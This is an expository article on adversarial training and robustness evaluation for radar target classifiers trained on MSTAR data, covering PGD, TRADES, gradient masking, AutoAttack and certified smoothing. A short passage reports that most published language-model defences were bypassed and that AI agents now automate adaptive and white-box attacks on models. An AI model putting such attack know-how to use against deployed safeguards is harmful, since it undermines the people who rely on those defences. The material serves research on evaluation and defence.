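# Adversarial training of radar target classifiers: methods, reported gains and how well they hold up

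## Radar target classifiers and how adversarial training works

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learned classifier harder to mislead. The developer alters each training example, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, then trains the classifier to label the altered example correctly. The method comes from research on photographs and handwritten digits. Radar researchers have since applied it to automatic target recognition, the task of identifying a vehicle or aircraft from the radar energy it reflects.

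Radar suits that task because it works day and night, in all weather and over long distances (Lang, Fu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing*, 2020). Many recent radar classifiers are deep neural networks, layered functions whose adjustable numbers (weights) the developer fits to labelled examples. They do very well on ordinary test data but badly on data that someone has altered on purpose. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reviews early radar studies that borrowed attacks from research on photographs and found that extremely small changes were enough to cause errors.

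### SAR images and range profiles

A radar transmits pulses and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the object that reflected it, so telling objects apart along the line of sight (the range direction) is comparatively easy. Telling them apart sideways is harder because sideways resolution depends on antenna length. According to NASA Earthdata's *what is sar*, a satellite using a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna some 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead uses a short antenna on a moving aircraft or satellite, records echoes from many positions along its path, and combines them as if one very long antenna had collected them.

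Peng and colleagues describe how a radar forms close-up images of vehicles. The radar samples the echo over a range of frequencies and viewing angles, which yields a fan-shaped grid of complex numbers. The processor resamples the fan onto a rectangular grid, multiplies it by a window function, pads it with zeros and applies a two-dimensional inverse Fourier transform. The magnitude of the result is the image. For the standard vehicle data, they use a centre frequency of 9.6 GHz, a bandwidth B of 0.59 GHz and viewing angles spanning about 3 degrees. Before padding, the pixel spacing in range is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light, or roughly 25 cm.

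With those settings, the model has 85 × 85 samples, which zero-padding expands to 128 × 128 pixels, so neighbouring pixels share information. An attacker who edits all 16,384 pixels freely can therefore create patterns that no real echo would produce.

A SAR image of a vehicle looks little like a photograph of it. At high frequencies, a target's echo is approximately the sum of the responses from its scattering centres, the points and edges that return a strong, localised echo. The attributed scattering centre model, which Peng and colleagues use, describes each scattering centre by seven numbers: its strength, two position coordinates, how its echo varies with frequency and with viewing angle, its length and its orientation. A sphere, or a corner where three plates meet, gives a compact bright spot. A cylinder, or two plates meeting along a line, can give a streak several pixels long. The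 imaging process also surrounds strong responses with side lobes, fainter ripples that spread beyond the reflector's true position.

The radar beam arrives from the side, so the vehicle blocks it from reaching the ground behind. That ground returns no echo and appears in the image as a dark shadow, whose outline carries a good deal of information about the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) cites earlier work in which a network given only the shadow region reached 77.0% accuracy.

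The ground itself has a grainy texture called speckle. Each resolution cell contains many small reflectors, such as blades of grass or stones, and their echoes interfere. Where they happen to reinforce one another the pixel is bright, and where they cancel it is dark, even if the ground is uniform. Speckle differs from receiver noise in one respect: a second acquisition under identical conditions reproduces it, as the Alaska Satellite Facility explains in *SAR*. Averaging several images of the same scene, a procedure known as multi-looking, reduces it. (Its statistics give both attackers and defenders something to work with.)

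A high-resolution range profile (HRRP) is a plot of echo strength against distance along the line of sight, and it needs no synthetic aperture. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat it as a one-dimensional radar image in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*. Echoes from all parts of the target at the same distance add up in a single range cell, so the profile shows the target's structure in depth but not across its width. The profile also changes as the target turns. Of the four HRRP attack studies in their review, three used the same three aircraft (the Yak-42, the An-26 and a Cessna) and one used profiles derived from SAR images of ground vehicles.

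### The ten-class MSTAR task

Those SAR images come from MSTAR, a public dataset that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory released in the late 1990s. An airborne X-band radar with one-foot resolution imaged military vehicles from all sides, at intervals of about one degree. Each image is a chip, a cut-out of 128 × 128 pixels with one vehicle at its centre.

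In the standard ten-class task, developers train on chips taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test on chips taken at 15°. The classes are four armoured personnel carriers (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70), two tanks (T62, T72), a bulldozer (D7), a truck (ZIL131), an air-defence vehicle (ZSU234) and a self-propelled artillery piece (2S1). Peng and colleagues count 2,747 training chips, with between 232 and 299 per class, and 2,425 test chips. They use one serial number, meaning one physical vehicle, per class. Other papers, including Shaya's, report 3,671 training and 3,203 test chips for the same ten classes. These larger sets include more examples of the BMP2 and the T72, so two results reported "on MSTAR" may come from different data.

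Every chip contains a vehicle, and the classifier must always pick one of ten names, with no class for empty ground or an unfamiliar object. Ordinary networks have high clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. The eight that Peng and colleagues trained scored between 96.3% and 98.1%, and Shaya's scored 99.1%. Some of that accuracy comes from the background, since the same type of network still reached 73.3% with the vehicle blanked out.

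### Adversarial examples and their limits

Write x for a chip, y for its true class and F for the classifier. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which F(x + δ) ≠ y, where the change δ stays within a set limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. What it permits depends on how one measures the size of δ, and three measures are common:

- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 allows every pixel to move by up to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.
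- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, the ordinary length of δ.
- The l0 norm is the number of pixels changed, whatever the amount.

The same δ can have a different size under each norm. Changing all 16,384 pixels of an MSTAR chip by 8/255 gives an l∞ size of 0.031, an l2 size of about 4.0 and an l0 size of 16,384, while turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under all three. An ε therefore means little unless its norm is stated. The review by Gao and colleagues lists SAR attacks under all of these norms, and several of the attacks use more than one.

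For photographs, the limits on how much an attack may change the input are based on precision and perception. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of differences smaller than that. The usual limits are several times larger, but the changes are still hard for a person to see. This reasoning only partly applies to radar, because someone who wants to hide a tank from a radar changes the tank, its surroundings or the echo rather than pixels. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues remark that the right set of permitted changes depends on the domain.

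### FGSM and PGD

Training a network and attacking it both use the gradient of its loss. For a network with weights θ and an image x of true class y, the loss L(θ, x, y) grows as the network gives less probability to the true class. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker who has the network can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, and change the pixel values to raise the loss. An attack that uses the gradients of the model under test is called a white-box attack.

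Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel by the full perturbation budget, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. It was designed for speed and needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM does not look for the best possible perturbation. Attacks that take many small steps find better perturbations.

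Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those steps. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update from step t to step t + 1 is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any input that has left the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Under an l∞ limit this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value; implementations also clip to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the budget. For an l2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Seven such steps could carry a pixel 14/255 away, so the projection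 does real work.

They also tested the strength of the attack by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It kept arriving at different perturbations with nearly equal loss and no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is evidence about typical networks but not a proof, since an isolated and much worse perturbation could still exist. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), 20-step PGD reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.01% to 0.00%.

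### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that changes of 3% per pixel can do this. Goodfellow and colleagues give an explanation that needs only a linear classifier, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w · x. A change δ moves the score by w · δ. Under an l∞ limit, the attacker does best by shifting every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by

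ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

An MSTAR chip has n = 16,384 pixels. If every weight has size 0.001 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, each pixel contributes only 0.0000314, but all of them together contribute 0.001 × 0.0314 × 16,384, or about 0.51.

If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each pixel's change, the changes are the same size as before but their contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of ε × m × √n, or 0.001 × 0.0314 × 128, which is about 0.004. The chosen change is 128 times as strong as the typical random one. If the score is 0.1 from the decision threshold, a random change would have to be a 25-standard-deviation event to cross it, while the chosen change moves the score five times the distance needed.

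The ratio is √n, where n is the number of input values, so it would be 16 for a range profile of 256 cells. That is still large, but it suggests that an attacker gains less from coordination when the input has fewer values.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the common building blocks of neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. A control experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, supports this. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Training with random ±ε noise on each pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training data is therefore no substitute for adding adversarial examples, and by the same logic, the speckle already present in radar images is unlikely to give much protection.

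### The training objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the largest loss (the inner maximum), and the developer trains the network to minimize the average of that worst-case loss (the outer minimum). If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every input, no permitted change could fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, and PGD only finds a large loss, not necessarily the largest.

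With K-step PGD as the inner attack, one training step on MSTAR would run as follows.

1. The program draws a small batch of training chips with their labels.
2. It adds a random change within the budget to each chip.
3. Holding the weights fixed, it computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the budget. It does this K times.
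4. It passes the altered chips through the network with their true labels and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss and moves on to the next batch.

The next attack then targets the new weights, so the adversarial examples change as the network does, unlike a fixed set added to the training data.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true inner maximum still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks, which are not differentiable everywhere and for which training finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the training loss still falls steadily.

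The results of adversarial training depend on the inner attack and the size of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on equal parts clean and FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfit to that narrow kind of change and had no resistance to PGD. Their small networks, when trained against PGD, assigned every input to a single class, even though the same networks could learn the task from clean data. This is relevant to radar because designers often favour compact models. AConvNet, a network built for SAR, has about 300,000 weights, compared with 23.5 million for ResNet50, a network commonly used for photographs.

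On CIFAR-10, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD, all at 8/255. The network therefore still misclassified more than half of the images under twenty-step PGD. Adversarial training nonetheless remained the standard approach to robustness in 2025, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025).

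### What it costs

K-step adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass through the network per batch, and adversarial training needs K more to build the perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, a factor of about 7. Their faster variant uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats every batch several times in a row. With eight repeats, it took 785 minutes and reached 46.82% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, slightly above the 45.84% of the full method, with clean accuracy about one point lower. MSTAR has under 3,000 training chips, so computation is less of an obstacle there than on large photographic sets, although Gao and colleagues list long training time as a drawback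 of adversarial training for radar.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain, because adversarial training resembles data augmentation, which normally helps. Tsipras and colleagues built a toy problem that shows how the loss can arise. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the true label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each mostly noise with a slight lean towards the true label. An ordinary classifier averages the weak features, which cancels the noise and gives an accuracy above 99%. But an attacker who can shift every feature by twice that small lean can reverse all the weak features, and the classifier's accuracy then drops below 1%. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features and rely on the strong one, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

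They prove that, in their setting, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − q has robust accuracy of at most 19q, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data does not raise this limit, because the conflict lies in the features themselves. Whether the same is true of SAR images has to be tested, but they have similar features, with thousands of pixels, many of them only weakly related to the vehicle.

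When training data is scarce, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy instead of lowering it. Tsipras and colleagues found this when they trained on small subsets, clearly for handwritten digits and less so for photographs. The perturbations acted as useful extra data, and clean accuracy suffered only as the training set grew. MSTAR has fewer than 300 chips per class, so a radar study that reports no loss of clean accuracy, or even a gain, is not necessarily suspect.

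For photographs, the clean accuracy typically lost to adversarial training is now well documented. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 adversarially trained models and could compare 184 of them with normally trained models of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with an l2 limit to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Only two models beat their normally trained counterparts, both by less than half a point. Bunzel complains that papers rarely report the normally trained model's accuracy beside the defended model's. The complaint applies equally to radar, where a clean accuracy of 95% on MSTAR would be a loss of four points, because an undefended network gets 99%. Researchers still propose training schemes to shrink this gap, such as *Robust Alignment* (2026).

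### TRADES

The best-known way to control the trade-off is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where a permitted change can tip them over. If a classifier misnames 2 of 100 clean chips and an attacker can tip another 30, its robust error is 32%. Standard adversarial training lowers the total without separating the parts. TRADES gives each part its own term:

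min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output. The first term measures classification error on clean inputs. The second penalises the difference between the output for a clean input and the output for the permitted perturbation that changes it most. The developer sets the second term's weight, 1/λ. The inner attack is again PGD, but it has to start from a copy of the input with a little random noise added, because at x′ = x the two outputs are equal and the gradient is zero. The second term doesn't use the label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it, which could be useful where labelled radar data are scarce.

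Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 network and testing with twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight in TRADES increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a steadily smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, whereas raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

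On handwritten digits, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small probably because the task is easier. Ordinary networks also score about 99% on MSTAR, but it has far fewer training images and much of each chip is speckled ground, so the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for radar has to be measured on radar data.

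## How to tell whether a robustness figure can be trusted

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as on the classifier. If a classifier still labels 80% of test chips correctly under one attack, a better attack might lower that figure, so it is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Nobody can try every attack, but some tests come much closer to the true figure than others.

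### Transfer attacks

The easiest test to run is a transfer attack. The tester computes adversarial examples on one network, often an undefended one, and feeds them to the defended network. A 2021 study of contrastive pretraining on SAR images attacked the undefended model this way.

Testing a defended network with adversarial examples crafted on an undefended one, known as a transfer attack, usually overstates robustness. The attack follows the undefended network's gradients towards weak points in that network's decision boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, so the defended network's weak points are probably elsewhere, and the attack does not search for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that even two networks of the same design can differ greatly internally if their training began from different random weights.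 It also notes that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a transfer attack can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. A classifier that keeps 90% of its accuracy under a transfer attack could still lose almost all of it under a white-box attack.

Robustness should be measured with white-box attacks even if a real opponent would not have the radar operator's network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle from cryptography that a defender should assume the opponent knows the design, except for a small secret, such as a key, that is easy to replace and hard to extract. A trained network is a poor secret by that standard, because replacing it means training another. White-box robustness also covers opponents who know less, so it is a stronger result than robustness to transfer attacks, which does not cover opponents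 who have the network.

Transfer attacks are a useful check on white-box results. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), networks trained on one-step adversarial examples resisted white-box one-step attacks but made more errors on one-step examples transferred from other networks. An attacker with full access to a network should never do worse than one without it, so the white-box result was misleading.

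### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a robustness figure too high. The defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the classifier's errors. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then fails to find adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget, so the tester records a high robust accuracy.

Rounding alone can make a classifier look robust to PGD. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Suppose the true class's score leads the next by 0.2. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but the lead becomes 200 and the next class's probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein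 (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can spoil gradients. Shattered gradients come from steps that have no usable derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from random steps, so the attacker gets a different gradient each time. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. Seven of the nine defences that one leading conference accepted in 2018 relied on these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on these effects, and its reported accuracy held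 up. This is a good reason to take adversarial training seriously for radar, provided the inner attack is strong.

Even then, masking can arise by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and different random seeds. One run had a robust accuracy of 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Another scored higher under PGD, at 28.72%, but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. A large gap like the second run's appeared in seven of ten runs with a TRADES weight of 3 and batches of 256 images, in all ten when the batches were cut to 128, and in none with a weight of 6 and batches of 256. MSTAR has only ten classes, which lowers the risk, but small batches raise it, and a developer with under 3,000 training chips may well choose them. A TRADES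 result on MSTAR measured only with PGD therefore needs confirmation from a second kind of attack.

### The AutoAttack ensemble

Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for every new defence.

The first, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its step size automatically. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε, and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This lets it explore the permitted set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

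The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the network's raw class scores, z. For true class y and a chosen wrong class t, the loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

where z₍₁₎ is the highest score, z₍₃₎ the third highest and z₍₄₎ the fourth highest. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 now changes nothing, because the factor cancels. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn, which on MSTAR is all of them. The formula needs a fourth-highest score, however, so standard AutoAttack cannot run on a classifier with three classes, such as those in the three-aircraft range-profile studies.

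The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than for the largest loss within the budget. It uses gradients to make a flat approximation of the boundary between the true class and a target class, and moves towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, making up to 5,000 queries.

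An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. The table gives some of Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The "k-winners" model zeroes all but the largest values in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes.

| Model | APGD-CE | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
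|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| k-winners | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

AutoAttack lowers the original figure by only about three points for the two standard forms of adversarial training, but by more than 30 for the other two models. A tester who had run only APGD-CE on the last model would have reported 89.48% for a classifier with no robustness. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for all but one of 49 models, and the gap exceeded ten points for 13 of them. A radar classifier tested only with PGD might therefore lose a few points under AutoAttack if it was carefully trained, but could lose all of its reported robustness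 if it masks gradients.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best-known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The k-winners defence shows why a fixed set of attacks may not be enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained version by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image to smooth out jumps in the model's output. This reduced its accuracy under attack from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

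### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. How to build it depends on what the defence adds to the classifier.

The first example is a filter g that cleans the image before it reaches the classifier f. If the filter is differentiable, the attacker can run PGD on the combination f(g(x)). If it isn't, the attacker can use a method that Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A filter is meant to leave the image roughly as it was, so g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly 1. At each step the attacker passes the image through the real filter and the classifier, computes the gradient with respect to the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered image. Each step is slightly wrong, but repeating them many times still leads to an adversarial example.

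BPDA is too weak an attack when a filter changes the image a lot. DiffPure is a filter built on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% when the attacker computed gradients through the filter. A heavy speckle filter may also need to be tested with gradients computed through it.

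If a defence drops random pixels or adds random noise, the gradient may change direction from one random draw to the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for many draws and steps along their mean, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). ME-Net, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone left it with 35% accuracy, and BPDA with an average over 40 draws left it with 15%. An adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, which is below the 40% or more that the same network achieves with adversarial training alone. The developers had trained it against an attack that didn't average over the randomness, so the added layer seems to have weakened the training.

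A detector tries to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly, so the attacker has to fool the classifier and pass the check. One detector adds noise to each input and rejects it if the class scores shift unusually. Its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. PGD is easy to catch in this way because it produces inputs on which the network is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues gave up the usual loss and chose an unaltered image xₜ from another class, then searched for a permitted change that minimises

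‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

so that the altered image produces nearly the same scores as a genuine image of the wrong class. The detector caught only 17% of these. After they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier. The trick is harder against an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are more difficult to steer.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. More recently, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve language-model defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported attack success near zero.

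It now looks possible to automate adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for image-classifier defences and asked for adversarial examples that would defeat them. One agent broke 75% of the 24 defences written as teaching exercises but 13% of the 51 taken from real research code. The best agent on the research code broke 21%. Those agents used models that are now well out of date. By March 2026, the agents in *Claudini* had devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Neither project involved radar, but a developer who wants an adaptive test of a radar defence no longer has to write all of it by hand.

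### Warning signs

A reader can sometimes find signs of a problem in a paper's numbers without running a new attack. Athalye and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* give several such signs, most of which follow from simple logic.

- FGSM fools the classifier more often than PGD does at the same budget. PGD can go wherever FGSM can, so it should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to gradients, beats a white-box one. In the k-winners row of the table above, Square Attack leaves 20.44% while the best gradient attack leaves 32.34%.
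- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Accuracy does not fall towards zero as the budget grows. With pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every chip into the same uniform grey image. The classifier must give them all the same answer, so its robust accuracy on ten balanced classes can be at most about 10%. A higher figure means that the attack failed.
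- Extra steps and restarts make no difference, even in comparison with a single step, while accuracy stays high.

A sound attack succeeds clearly more often with many steps than with one, but its success rate eventually levels off. A rate that is flat from the start suggests that the gradients are not helping the attack find adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate has stopped rising. If it still rises, the original attack had not finished and the reported accuracy is too high.

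None of these signs is conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have begun to wrongly treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence does not mask gradients. Readers cannot check for the signs when a paper reports only one attack at one budget.

### Sampling error and training runs

Suppose that an attack is sound and that a classifier keeps 75.7% robust accuracy on the 2,425 test chips of MSTAR. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is

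√(0.757 × 0.243 / 2,425) ≈ 0.0087

The 95% interval around 75.7% extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±1.7 points (74.0% to 77.4%). The interval for the difference between two classifiers tested on separate sets of this size is about ±2.4 points. Testing both on the same chips can narrow it, but only if the researchers compare the results chip by chip. With 500 test chips, the interval around 75.7% widens to ±3.8 points.

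The true uncertainty is larger than ±1.7 points because MSTAR chips aren't independent. Many show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, and these 2,425 cover only ten vehicles. That figure describes how the result might vary with more chips of those ten vehicles, but not with a different T72.

The interval also does not cover variation between training runs. In the TRADES experiments of Li and colleagues, two runs that differed only in their random seed were almost ten points apart under AutoAttack. That was a case of masking, and ordinary variation should be smaller, but a two-point gain from one run of each method is still weak evidence that one method is better. The mean and spread of several runs of each would be much stronger evidence.

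### Why different budgets cannot share a ranking

Robust accuracy can change greatly with the perturbation budget. One randomised CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested had 47.97% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. Comparing the 47.97% with another model's 44% at 8/255 would make the randomised model look better, although it is far worse at the same budget.

Even two budgets of 8/255 may not be equal on radar images, because echo strengths span a huge range and researchers can scale them to pixel values in different ways. Suppose one team divides each chip's magnitudes by the largest value, and another takes logarithms first and maps a range of 40 decibels onto 0 to 1. For the first team, a ground pixel at 1% of the maximum can rise from 0.010 to 0.041, which makes the echo four times as strong, a change of about 12 decibels. For the second, the same budget allows a change of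 only 1.25 decibels, or about 16% in magnitude. On the brightest pixels, the first team's attacker can lower the magnitude by only about 0.3 decibels, while the second's can still lower it by 1.25.

The safest comparison is between a defended and an undefended classifier in the same study, using the same image chips, scaling and attack. A curve of accuracy against perturbation budget is even better, because it also shows whether the attack succeeds once the perturbation is large enough.

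### Randomised smoothing

All of these tests can only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. Certified defences approach it from the other side, with a proof that no change below some size can alter the answer. The method that scales best to large networks is randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee. It classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability at least p, where p > ½, then no change with an l2 size below

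R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In practice, as *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out, a program uses one batch of noisy copies to guess the top class and a second to find a lower confidence limit for p. The guarantee holds for each tested input, not for inputs in general.

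For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. That is small for an MSTAR chip, where changing every pixel by 8/255 has an l2 size of about 4.0. Covering that change at the same p would require a σ of about 1.7, far more than the whole range of pixel values, and the noise would hide the vehicle.

Apparently only one study has tried the method on SAR images. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied it to 500 MSTAR chips, with 100 noisy copies of each. Clean accuracy was 99.45% at σ = 0.002 but fell to 28.91% at σ = 0.01 and 20.00% at σ = 0.02. This drop suggests that the classifier had not seen this kind of noise in training. Under PGD at ε = 0.005, accuracy was 0.00% with the smallest noise and 20.55% with the largest. The 20.55% isn't evidence of robustness, because the classifier did no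 better on clean chips at that noise level.

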